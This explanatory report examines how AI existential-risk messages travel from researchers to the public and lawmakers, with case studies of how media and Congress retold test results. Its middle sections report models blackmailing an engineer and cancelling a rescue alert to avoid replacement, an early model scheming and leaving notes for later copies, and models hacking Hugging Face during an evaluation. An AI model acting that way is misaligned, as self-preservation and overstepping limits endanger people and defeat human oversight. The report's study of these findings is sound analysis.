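# How AI existential-risk concerns are communicated to the public and policymakers

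## The messages, the speakers and the audiences

Some AI researchers and company leaders think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. This is usually called existential risk. Until about 2022, most of the people who worried about it talked to one another, to computer scientists and to a few rich donors. They now talk to parliaments, television audiences and people who watch science videos on YouTube. Others in the field think the worry is misplaced or distracts from more important concerns, and they address the same audiences.

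### The argument, and the reasons to doubt it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote one of the leading versions of the case for worry, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates as six claims about the years to 2070. It will become possible and affordable to build very capable AI systems that act on their own towards goals, and there will be strong incentives to build them. Making these systems pursue what their developers or users intend will be hard. This problem, and the research on it, is called alignment. Developers often reward a system for some measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system can do well on that measure without achieving the real aim. For example, one experimental agent, rewarded for having few dry tomato plants in view, learned to put a bucket over its head. A system with the wrong goals may still look good enough to release.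 Some such systems will then seek power over people, because having more resources and nobody able to switch it off helps a system achieve almost any goal. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. The power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost control altogether, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks.

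Thorstad thinks the argument fails when it infers what a system would do from what would be useful to it. Money helps with nearly everything a person wants, but hardly anyone robs a bank, because people care about other things too. The argument leads to catastrophe only if systems are so indifferent to everything else that they would accept humanity's ruin to gain power, and many of the documented failures, like the tomato agent's, come from very simple programs. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused on moral grounds. This is thin evidence because a system with bad aims would have reason to hide them, as Thorstad acknowledges in the same paper. Other sceptics doubt that anyone can build such capable systems by 2070, though fast progress has weakened this objection. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan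 (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that whatever a rogue AI might do, a reckless or malicious human with AI's help could probably do much sooner. They would prioritise the harms that AI already causes or may soon cause, such as bias, misinformation, job loss and surveillance.

### What gets passed on, by whom and to whom

Specialists communicate four kinds of message: technical findings, numerical estimates, governance proposals and the argument that AI poses an existential risk. One technical finding, for instance, is a laboratory test in which a chatbot resorts to blackmail to avoid shutdown. The estimates are timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The proposals include a pause (a temporary stop or slowdown in developing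 the most capable systems) and a prohibition (a legal ban on developing superintelligence, usually until stated conditions are met). All four kinds of message are easily distorted when people pass them on. Someone who reads about a test result without its set-up may think it happened to a customer, and a p(doom) of 10% means little without the date and the kind of catastrophe the speaker had in mind.

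The full argument is hard to convey in a conversation with a stranger. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, told a room of video makers in Berkeley that terms such as "mesa-optimizers" (roughly, trained systems that have acquired aims of their own) mean nothing to outsiders. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that he tells people in bars and Ubers, "I think we might all die." That sentence keeps the argument's hedges but omits all six of its steps. It also reflects a choice of frame, the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. Ladish could instead have led with jobs, children or national security. The messenger, the person or organization an audience hears the message from, may matter as much as the frame. A warning of extinction can sound quite different from a retired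 professor than from a company that sells AI.

The speakers include academics, the leaders and staff of AI companies, officials, critics of the warnings, and AI safety groups, which are organisations that work to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI through research, policy work or campaigning. They are harder to sort by what they want. *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an AFP article published by eNCA in September 2026, divides them into two warring camps and a cautious middle. Its "doomers", a label that opponents use as an insult, include Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic; the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. The opposing camp, the accelerationists, includes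 the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Accelerationists oppose regulation and accuse the doomers of fronting for companies that want rules to crush their rivals. AFP also puts Yann LeCun in this camp. He shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and calls their fears overblown. The middle group consists of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which talk about safety while keeping on good terms with Washington.

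AFP's map leaves out people who think AI is dangerous in other ways. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen adds an ethics and bias camp, which grew in the mid-2010s out of research on racial bias in facial recognition and sentencing tools. Its leading figure is Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google, and its members ask why speculative dangers get the attention when people are already being hurt. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton reject predictions of both utopia and doom, and expect AI to be transformative in the way electricity was. Justen considers their view a position without a movement behind it.

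The camps are also divided internally. Some safety advocates see Anthropic as a hypocrite for building what it fears, while others see it as the careful company that may avert disaster. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how the American right has split between technology libertarians such as Andreessen and nationalist populists such as Steve Bannon. A newer group, the "AI populists", cuts across these camps. The writer Jasmine Sun, in a June 2026 interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, said they see AI as one more way for corporate elites to gather power and have mostly fought it by opposing data centres. People who map the debate also have positions in it. Justen, for example, works for a journalism centre that receives money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that has funded AI safety work on a large scale.

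Audiences differ in what they can do with a message. Lawmakers vote on bills and consider what their voters think. Ministers and civil servants draft rules and negotiate with other governments, so they need more detail than a slogan gives. Journalists pass the message on to everyone else, which is presumably why Justen's guide began as a talk for new AI reporters. The difficulty with the general public is salience, meaning how much an issue is on people's minds and affects their choices. A voter can sincerely agree with a pollster that AI might end humanity and never think about it again.

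### Talking to the few, 2014 to early 2023

The idea that AI could pose an existential risk predates the systems that now prompt concern. The chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) starts with a newspaper article from 1863, and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI repeatedly improves itself. In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which became the standard text of the modern effort to have the idea taken seriously. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, released an open letter in which AI experts called research on making AI robust and beneficial "important and timely". Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research the same month.

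Bostrom's bestselling book had brought the risk to the public's attention, but the requests that followed went to researchers, universities and funders. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over roughly a decade on nonprofits and grants meant to persuade elite institutions that the risk was serious. The money paid to train people who took jobs in AI companies, think tanks and the federal government.

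Part of the reason lay in how people worried about AI understood the problem. They thought the danger was that programmers would specify a machine's goals badly, so programmers were the people who had to hear about it. Pueyo, an ecologist who favours an economy without growth, complained that the field treated a political question as a technical one. He called its strategies "technocratic", meaning that they kept the matter within limited circles. His strongest evidence is a line from a 2008–09 panel of the main American AI association, which said AI researchers should lead on the ethical and legal issues "and not leave it to others!" He also noted that a 2015 letter against autonomous weapons gave the wish to prevent a public backlash against AI as one of its motives. These texts show experts who wanted to keep the lead, but it is harder to tell from them whether those experts feared the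 public or merely thought it had nothing to contribute.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought experts an audience they had not necessarily sought. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers in March 2023 to pause their most advanced work for half a year. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it (Goudarzi, 2023), but few of them worked at the leading AI companies.

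### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement on AI and human extinction. Its signatories wanted the world to give reducing this risk the same kind of priority as dangers on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not explain how or when AI might cause extinction, and it proposed no policy.

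Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, wanted the statement to be that short. Experts who shared a general fear disagreed about what would go wrong and what to do, and listing 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message", he said, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). He also worried that "people might object to small details" in a longer text, according to Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recently criticised the March letter for lacking technical nuance about where a pause was needed.

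The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found the gravest risks hard to voice, and that the list of names was also meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Each worried scientist would see who else was worried, and would know that the others could see it too. David Krueger of Cambridge, who helped to push for the statement, told reporters that colleagues used to mock him for his concern. In Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn*, he said scientists held back partly because they did not want to seem to be talking about machine consciousness or magic, though he thinks the danger requires neither.

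The short statement succeeded in attracting prominent signatories. More than 350 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists the researchers who wrote the standard textbook on AI and a former president of Estonia. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. When it appeared, however, it lacked the signatures of Musk and Steve Wozniak, the best-known signatories of the March letter, and of anyone at Meta.

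Keeping the statement short meant leaving out content. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement, and that neither explained how AI might cause extinction. Meyer suspected that the vagueness attracted the company chiefs, since the sentence advertised the power of their product without committing them to anything. That suspicion fits the sentence but is less fair to the signatories, since Altman had asked the Senate for regulation that same month and had also proposed licences for large models and an international agency. Lazar and colleagues thought this made things worse, because the kind of rules industry leaders wanted would cement those leaders' own position.

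Lazar and colleagues also posed a dilemma to the signatories. If they believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. If they believed the danger was further off and depended on some unpredictable advance, more urgent harms should come first. Hendrycks gave a partial answer in the press release, where he said that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and that it was "not too early" to set up institutions for the risks of AI. This seems right, since a distant danger can still call for early work, but it does not establish that the danger from AI belongs beside nuclear war. The statement supported that comparison only with the standing of its signatories.

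Other critics objected less to the reasoning than to the attention extinction risk was getting. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about the harm corporations do in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction*, the researcher Deborah Raji asked why a harm had to be existential before it could matter. The press release did say that the world must address harms already under way, but the widely reprinted sentence did not mention them.

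The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, expressed the hope that the statement would move extinction further into the "Overton window", the range of views that a person can hold in public without ridicule. One signatory later wrote beneath the announcement that the statement had done so, and reported showing it to business leaders and government officials in almost every talk. This is good evidence that the statement was useful to people making the case, but weak evidence of what changed minds, because ChatGPT's spread, the March letter and Hinton's departure from Google all fell within the same few months.

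### Talking to everyone

For a while, appealing to elites seemed to work. In November 2023 the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging the possibility of catastrophic harm. By the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, some scientists had lost patience. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, demanding "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry".

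Passing legislation proved harder than issuing declarations. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, the researcher Nate Soares recalls colleagues who thought that a failed AI bill had been slightly too controversial and might have passed in a weaker form. Soares drew the opposite lesson. Senator Ted Cruz had answered calls for regulation by talking about the race with China, and J. D. Vance by talking about rules that protect big incumbents. Neither was arguing about extinction, which Soares took as a sign that the softened message had hidden its point. The quotations don't show that a blunter message would have persuaded either of them.

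Soares and Yudkowsky made the blunt case to general readers in September 2025 in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On 22 October the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the signatories at launch included Hinton, Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. They did not include the company chiefs who had signed the May 2023 statement, as Hendrycks's reasoning would predict for a statement that calls for action.

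By April 2026 safety groups were paying for YouTube videos and running fellowships for social media creators. Ladish explained to The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was now plenty of research on how AI might escape human control, but still few people who could communicate it. Andrea Miotti, who founded the British group ControlAI, spoke of a "massive awareness gap". Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. Growing anger at AI companies on both the left and the right gave safety groups an opportunity to raise awareness.

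Reaching a mass audience involves a bargain similar to that of 2023. Many of the new allies do not share the fear of extinction, and some of the sponsored videos never mention it. As the coalition grows, its size becomes a weaker measure of how widely that fear is shared. The starkest warnings of 2026, however, came from inside a company, without a sponsor. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in posts that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The company's alignment science lead replied that Coxon was correct, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

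### What each kind of evidence can answer

People on every side make confident claims about which messages work, and the evidence for those claims varies widely. Only a randomised experiment can isolate a message's effect. Researchers randomly assign people to a treatment group, which sees the message, or a control group, which sees something neutral or nothing, and then compare the groups' answers. View counts and polls taken after a campaign lack this comparison, though they may answer questions that an experiment cannot.

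| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of texts | What changed between a paper or proposal and its public version? | Whether the audience noticed |
| Expert surveys | What do specialists believe, and how widely do they differ? | Whether they are right |
| Media studies | How much coverage does the risk get, and in what frame? | What readers took from it |
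| Opinion polls | What do people answer when asked? | Salience, and the effect of the wording |
| Randomised experiments | Does this message change these people's answers? | Whether the change lasts, or affects votes |
| Campaign reports | How many views, signatures or meetings did a group obtain? | What would have happened without the group, which usually does its own counting |
| Legislative and funding records | Who proposed, voted for or paid for what? | Why they did it |
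| Accounts from inside the field | What reasons do speakers give for their choices? | How typical, and how candid, they are |

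## From research paper to public claim

Laboratory findings are the easiest messages to trace from specialists to the public, because the original report, the headlines and the speeches are all on record. For example, in May 2025 Anthropic released its chatbot Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a technical document describing the developer's tests of a new model. A short passage in the card concerned blackmail. News sites reported it the next day, members of Congress were asking about it five weeks later, and a YouTube video about the follow-up study eventually drew 10 million views.

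### The experiment

By Anthropic's account, testers asked Claude to act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The testers also told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing Claude's values, and more often when they implied that the new system's values were different.

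The 84% blackmail rate is consistent with Anthropic's description of such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit", because it applies only to a scenario that left the model two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic saw no sign of the behaviour in ordinary use and did not think it amounted to a major new risk.

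In June the company published a larger study of 16 models from several developers. The study added a harsher scenario, in which the executive who plans to replace the model is trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. An automatic alert is about to summon the emergency services, and the model can cancel it. The researchers had told the models to promote American interests, and the planned replacement had different goals. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the study's main charts and caveats in *Agentic Misalignment*.

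Most of the rates below come from Willison, who notes that the researchers ran each model 100 times. The blackmail rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. The three lowest blackmail rates come from the news site iAfrica and are from adapted versions of the test. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had misunderstood the original prompts. A dash means these sources give no figure.

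| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Cancelled the rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | – | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 22% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | – | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12% (adapted test) | – |
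| o3 | 9% (adapted test) | – |
| o4-mini | 1% (adapted test) | – |

The researchers hedged these results heavily. They called the server-room scenario "highly unrealistic" and said they had deliberately closed off the ethical options. They also worried about a "Chekhov's gun" effect. Their prompts put the affair, the shutdown and the means of acting on them side by side, and a model might use these details just because they were there. They knew of no case of this behaviour in real use. Their main claim was that current safety training does not reliably prevent it, and the numbers support that.

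### The first retellings

Some of the test's conditions were left out before journalists reported on it. When Claude Opus 4 came out, Aengus Lynch, who described himself as a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted that "we see blackmail across all frontier models", whatever their goals. He did not mention that the testers had removed the alternatives. The BBC quoted his post in *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, a headline that also doesn't mention the test. The article itself is careful, though, and describes the invented company, the two options and the model's preference for pleading.

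Nolan's article has the same structure. The headline gives the 96% figure, and the text quotes the researchers saying that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". Nolan calls DeepSeek's 79% the lowest rate, but it was the lowest only among the handful of models that Anthropic featured. Both reporters included the main caveats in the body of their articles, but someone who saw only the headlines would have read a claim about AI systems in general.

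Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the story to a House committee on 25 June, at a hearing about competition with China. According to the transcript from U.S. Congress (2025), he said the company had produced the behaviour "in an extreme experimental situation" and nobody had yet seen it in the real world. He did not mention the rate of the behaviour or the lack of alternatives. He added a claim that did not come from the experiment: "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." His first recommendation was to strengthen controls on chip exports to China.

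### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, told the creators' gathering in Berkeley that his video about the experiment flopped at first. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that it reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a word based on a detail he found deep in the research paper. A transcript in Playing in the World Game's *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025) appears to be of this video. The video's published source list, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, still refers to blackmail in its title.

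Spartz had some grounds for using the stronger word. Anthropic's charts use the term "lethal action", but Willison found that the researchers' own code included a folder named "murder" and a change labelled "better murder prompt". It is harder to tell how much the word helped the video reach an audience. The only evidence is one video maker's account of one video, and other things may have changed between the flop and the hit.

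The script opens with the claim that an AI "literally tried to murder a company employee". The explanation that this happened in an "experimental sting operation" comes about half a minute later. Most of the script's numbers are right.

| What the video claimed | What the study and its documents show |
|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini blackmailed the employee over 95% of the time | Close: 96% and 95% |
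| Claude Opus and GPT-4.1 left the man to die over half the time | Correct: 65% and 54% |
| "Claude Sonnet" did so over 90% of the time | True of Sonnet 3.6. The newer Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of runs and Sonnet 3.7 in none |
| The researchers "didn't even hint" at harm | They never asked for blackmail or killing. But the emergency message supplied the code that would cancel the rescue, and warned that using it could affect the trapped man's safety |
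| It is happening to "every major model" | GPT-4.5 cancelled the rescue in 7% of runs, and o4-mini blackmailed in 1% of its adapted test |
| The "godfathers of AI" endorsed the results | The source list cites talks by Hinton and Bengio that it dates to 2024, before the experiment |

The video also kept two findings that shorter accounts tended to omit. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. The researchers also sorted runs by whether Claude stated in its written reasoning that the scenario was real or a test. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it said the scenario was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. The script describes these statements as what the model "believed".

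A viewer could get nearly every figure right and still misunderstand the experiment. The script doesn't explain that the researchers had closed off the harmless options, or that the models pleaded when they could. It calls the prompts "totally neutral" and stresses that these are "the very same models that you use today". A viewer would naturally infer that an ordinary office chatbot, left unsupervised with the email, might decide to kill someone.

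The story changed again when people retold the video. In Asmongold TV's *AI just tried to kill someone to avoid shutdown*, a streamer watches it, reasons that every living thing wants to go on existing, and wonders whether AI is closer to sentience than people imagine, though the experiment did not test for sentience.

Members of Congress could question Clark directly. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, described the server-room test and asked Clark to confirm that the AI "chose to save itself and, essentially, kill the human". Clark replied that models "sometimes" take such actions in edge cases. "So the answer is yes," said Krishnamoorthi, and Clark agreed. The yes-or-no question left out the differences between models, which ranged from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which never cancelled the rescue, to DeepSeek-R1, which nearly always did.

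Neal Dunn, a Republican, emphasised that the blackmail had happened in an experiment, then asked whether his own computer might turn on him and use his banking data. Clark told him not to worry, because AI companies do this research and publish it. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took Dunn's side and complained that Clark kept pulling back from what Anthropic knew about the dangers. Whatever Anthropic knew, Clark's answer was a poor one, because publishing a test result tells people about a problem without fixing it.

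### A real break-in, July 2026

OpenAI's disclosure of an actual incident went through similar changes. On 21 July 2026 the company announced that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the OpenAI models' hacking ability. The models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had lowered their guardrails for the test.

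News outlets described the OpenAI hacking incident in different ways. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) presented it as an accident. The Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner's *World News July 21 2026* (2026) said the system hacked "on its own". Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) attributed the claim that the model went rogue to OpenAI, though the sentence it quoted from Sam Altman describes "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". The headline of another Associated Press story, O'Brien's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), hints that the company was shifting responsibility.

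By 10 August, Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) had written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that "OpenAI lost control of an AI model", which then hacked another company. His letter did not mention the evaluation or the lowered guardrails. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026), reporting on the letter, stated as fact that all three companies had reported incidents "in which models went rogue". A statement from Sanders's office went a little further and presented his interpretation as the companies' admission, saying they had "acknowledged instances of their AI escaping human control".

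Sanders's wording is easier to defend than the video's. "Lost control" is a reasonable description of models getting out of a testing environment and breaking into a real company. But the missing context still matters, because OpenAI had lowered the guardrails. That makes the break-in better evidence about how safely OpenAI ran its tests than about the chatbot its customers use.

### Four recurrent changes

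The most common change is that a finding loses its conditions. A phrase such as "in a test built to tempt it" takes up space and weakens a sentence, so editors, senators and researchers on social media cut it first. Whether the cut misleads depends on the condition. To understand the 84% figure, readers need to know that Claude had only two options, but they don't need the name of the invented company.

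Public accounts of a study can also turn a rate into a general statement about what AI does. Anthropic had written that models from all developers misbehaved "in at least some cases". Harvey (2025), in *When AI Goes Rogue*, told readers of the technology site eWeek that every major model tested "did the same thing", under a headline saying that all AI models will resort to blackmail. Çelebi (2025), in *Anthropic finds*, reported one model's blackmail rate of 96% of runs as 96% of top AI models. Specialists do this too. The legal research group LawAI called blackmail "nearly ubiquitous" based on five of the sixteen models, which did not include those with low rates.

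Writers also add words that imply intent. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) described a model that could "scheme, deceive and attempt to blackmail humans". Such words have some basis, since the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical before recommending it. But Anthropic found that Claude's written reasoning often omits things that influence its behaviour, so it is an unreliable guide to what produced the blackmail email.

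These words may do less damage than critics fear. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave American readers neutral articles about AI, with or without human-like wording. The wording had little or no effect on their views, although separate articles warning of AI's dangers did shift opinions. The experiment tested calm explanatory prose in a single sitting, so it doesn't show what effect years of reading "rogue" and "murder" might have.

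The last change is reporting a model's ability as its tendency. Ability is what a model can do when someone pushes it, and tendency is what it does in everyday use. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* makes this change in its first sentence, where the model can blackmail developers "and isn't afraid to use it". Almost any chatbot can write a threatening email, so the interesting finding was how often these models did so under a particular kind of pressure. Anthropic had said explicitly that it saw no such tendency in ordinary contexts.

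### Dismissing a real result

People who learn how artificial the scenario was can make the opposite mistake and dismiss the experiment as a stunt. Opponents of the safety groups already explain alarming AI news in a way that encourages this. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that David Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. Even if he is right about who spreads the stories, that doesn't affect whether a given experiment was sound.

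The blackmail study is more credible than the word "stunt" suggests. In the same server-room scenario, the rate of harmful behavior ranged from 0% to 94% across models, so the outcome depended on the models themselves, presumably on their training, and not just on the set-up. Claude also used the affair in 37% of runs after being explicitly told not to, which is hard to explain away. It blackmailed more often when it treated the situation as real, which counts against the view that the models were merely playing along.

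The Hugging Face break-in shows that a test can have victims outside the laboratory. It involved hacking, so it does not confirm that chatbots will blackmail anyone.

### The chimpanzee objection

A more serious criticism came from inside the field. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that the earlier researchers credited animals with human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdote and description, and never set out a strong theory of what they were testing. It urges AI researchers to avoid the same mistakes. Summerfield, Luettgau and their colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the dangers of AI, so it would be hard to dismiss them as opponents of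 such research.

According to the Claude Opus 4 system card, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of the model and reported that it "schemes and deceives at such high rates" that Anthropic should not deploy it. Apollo described instances in which the model tried to write self-spreading programs and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Anthropic thought these results came largely, though not entirely, from the early version's following harmful instructions in its prompts far too readily. In some other cases, an early version took on the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's previous research, probably because its training data included the published transcripts. A model that follows harmful instructions or imitates a deceptive character can be dangerous, but the remedy differs from the one for a model that schemes.

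Researchers who run these tests can reply that the best of them are no longer anecdotes. The blackmail study reported rates over repeated runs, varied the conditions and released its code. For the server-room scenario, the researchers also ran a control version in which the model had no reason to let the executive die, and excluded any model that cancelled the alert in more than 1% of those runs. Researchers can also argue that it makes sense to measure how often models send threatening emails before settling whether they have minds, because such an email does the same damage either way.

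Both replies are good but limited, and the first largely answers the charge of anecdote for this study. The demand for a theory is harder to meet. Counting emails in an invented office shows only what a model does in that office. Predicting what it will do in a real one, where it has more choices and the information is less conveniently arranged, requires explaining why it wrote the emails. The researchers' own worry about Chekhov's gun suggests they had not ruled out a fairly innocent explanation.

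### The official route

Governments have set up a slower channel, the International AI Safety Report, a regular scientific assessment commissioned by the countries that met at Bletchley Park in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel, and the experts had full discretion over the content. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, is one of the best-known people warning of extinction, so critics may suspect a slant, but the panel and the number of contributors make it harder for any one person's view to dominate.

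The second edition appeared on 3 February 2026. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, it reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it brings, but makes no specific policy recommendations. Its conclusions, as reported in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, are more hedged than most headlines. Research findings differ on how far AI will automate intellectual work. Early signs suggest that overall employment may not fall, although demand for entry-level creative workers is declining. On loss of control, the experts found that AI systems have become better at operating autonomously and that the risk remains.

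A finding in that form changes little when people repeat it, because it has no dramatic scene that they could retell without the conditions. But it also gives lawmakers little to react to, and it comes late. The February edition could not cover the Hugging Face break-in of July, whereas Sanders had presented his version to three chief executives within three weeks. Heise also lost some of the careful wording when it headlined the experts' review "Existing AI safety practices are insufficient".

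## Expert surveys and forecasts in public debate

Many of the numbers people quote about AI and extinction come from one series of surveys. AI Impacts, a research organisation, questioned AI researchers about the future of their field in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It released the 2024 results in 2026, and the blogger Scott Alexander summarised them in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). The 1,580 respondents to the 2024 survey had presented papers at large AI conferences, and most were academics who did not work for a company. More than half put the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

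### How the surveys work

Katja Grace, who has led all four waves, explained the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, using the 2023 wave as the example. Her team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published in six leading AI venues. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team paid respondents $50 and sent several reminders. A total of 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%, and about 95% of those who began reached the last page.

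Each respondent saw one of three versions of the main extinction question, chosen at random. The first asked for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. The second asked the same question but only about the next 100 years. The third asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome. The median answer was 5% for the first two versions and 10% for the third.

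Respondents who were asked about loss of control of AI ruining humanity gave a higher probability than those asked about AI advances ruining humanity in any way. The first outcome is one case of the second, so it can't be more likely. No individual was inconsistent, since different people answered each version. But the groups were large and random, so the difference in wording probably explains the result. Naming a mechanism may make the outcome easier to imagine.

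The dates depend even more on how the question is worded. In the first release of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, a date 13 years earlier than in the 2022 wave. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace acknowledges this problem in the FAQ, which lists the experts' inconsistency among the survey's most serious weaknesses and calls the forecasts "rough estimates".

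The wording also makes it hard to say how much opinion changed by 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the journal version of the 2023 results, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave an answer of at least 10%, depending on the question. "Over half" in 2024 could therefore be a large rise or almost none.

### One set of answers, three headlines

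Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities of catastrophe: 0, 0, 1, 5, 10, 10, 10, 20, 30 and 50%. A journalist could accurately summarise them in three ways.

| Headline | Calculation |
|---|---|
| "Typical AI expert sees 10% risk of catastrophe" | The median: the fifth and sixth answers in order are both 10% |
| "AI experts put risk of catastrophe at 13.6% on average" | The mean: the answers add up to 136, divided by ten |
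| "Six in ten AI experts see at least a 10% risk" | The share at or above a threshold: six of the ten answers |

The mean is sensitive to extreme answers. If the most worried researcher changed their answer from 50% to 99%, the mean would rise to 18.5% and the other two figures would not change. The threshold figure depends on the cutoff the writer chooses. At 20%, the third headline would be about three experts in ten. None of the headlines shows that two of the ten saw no risk.

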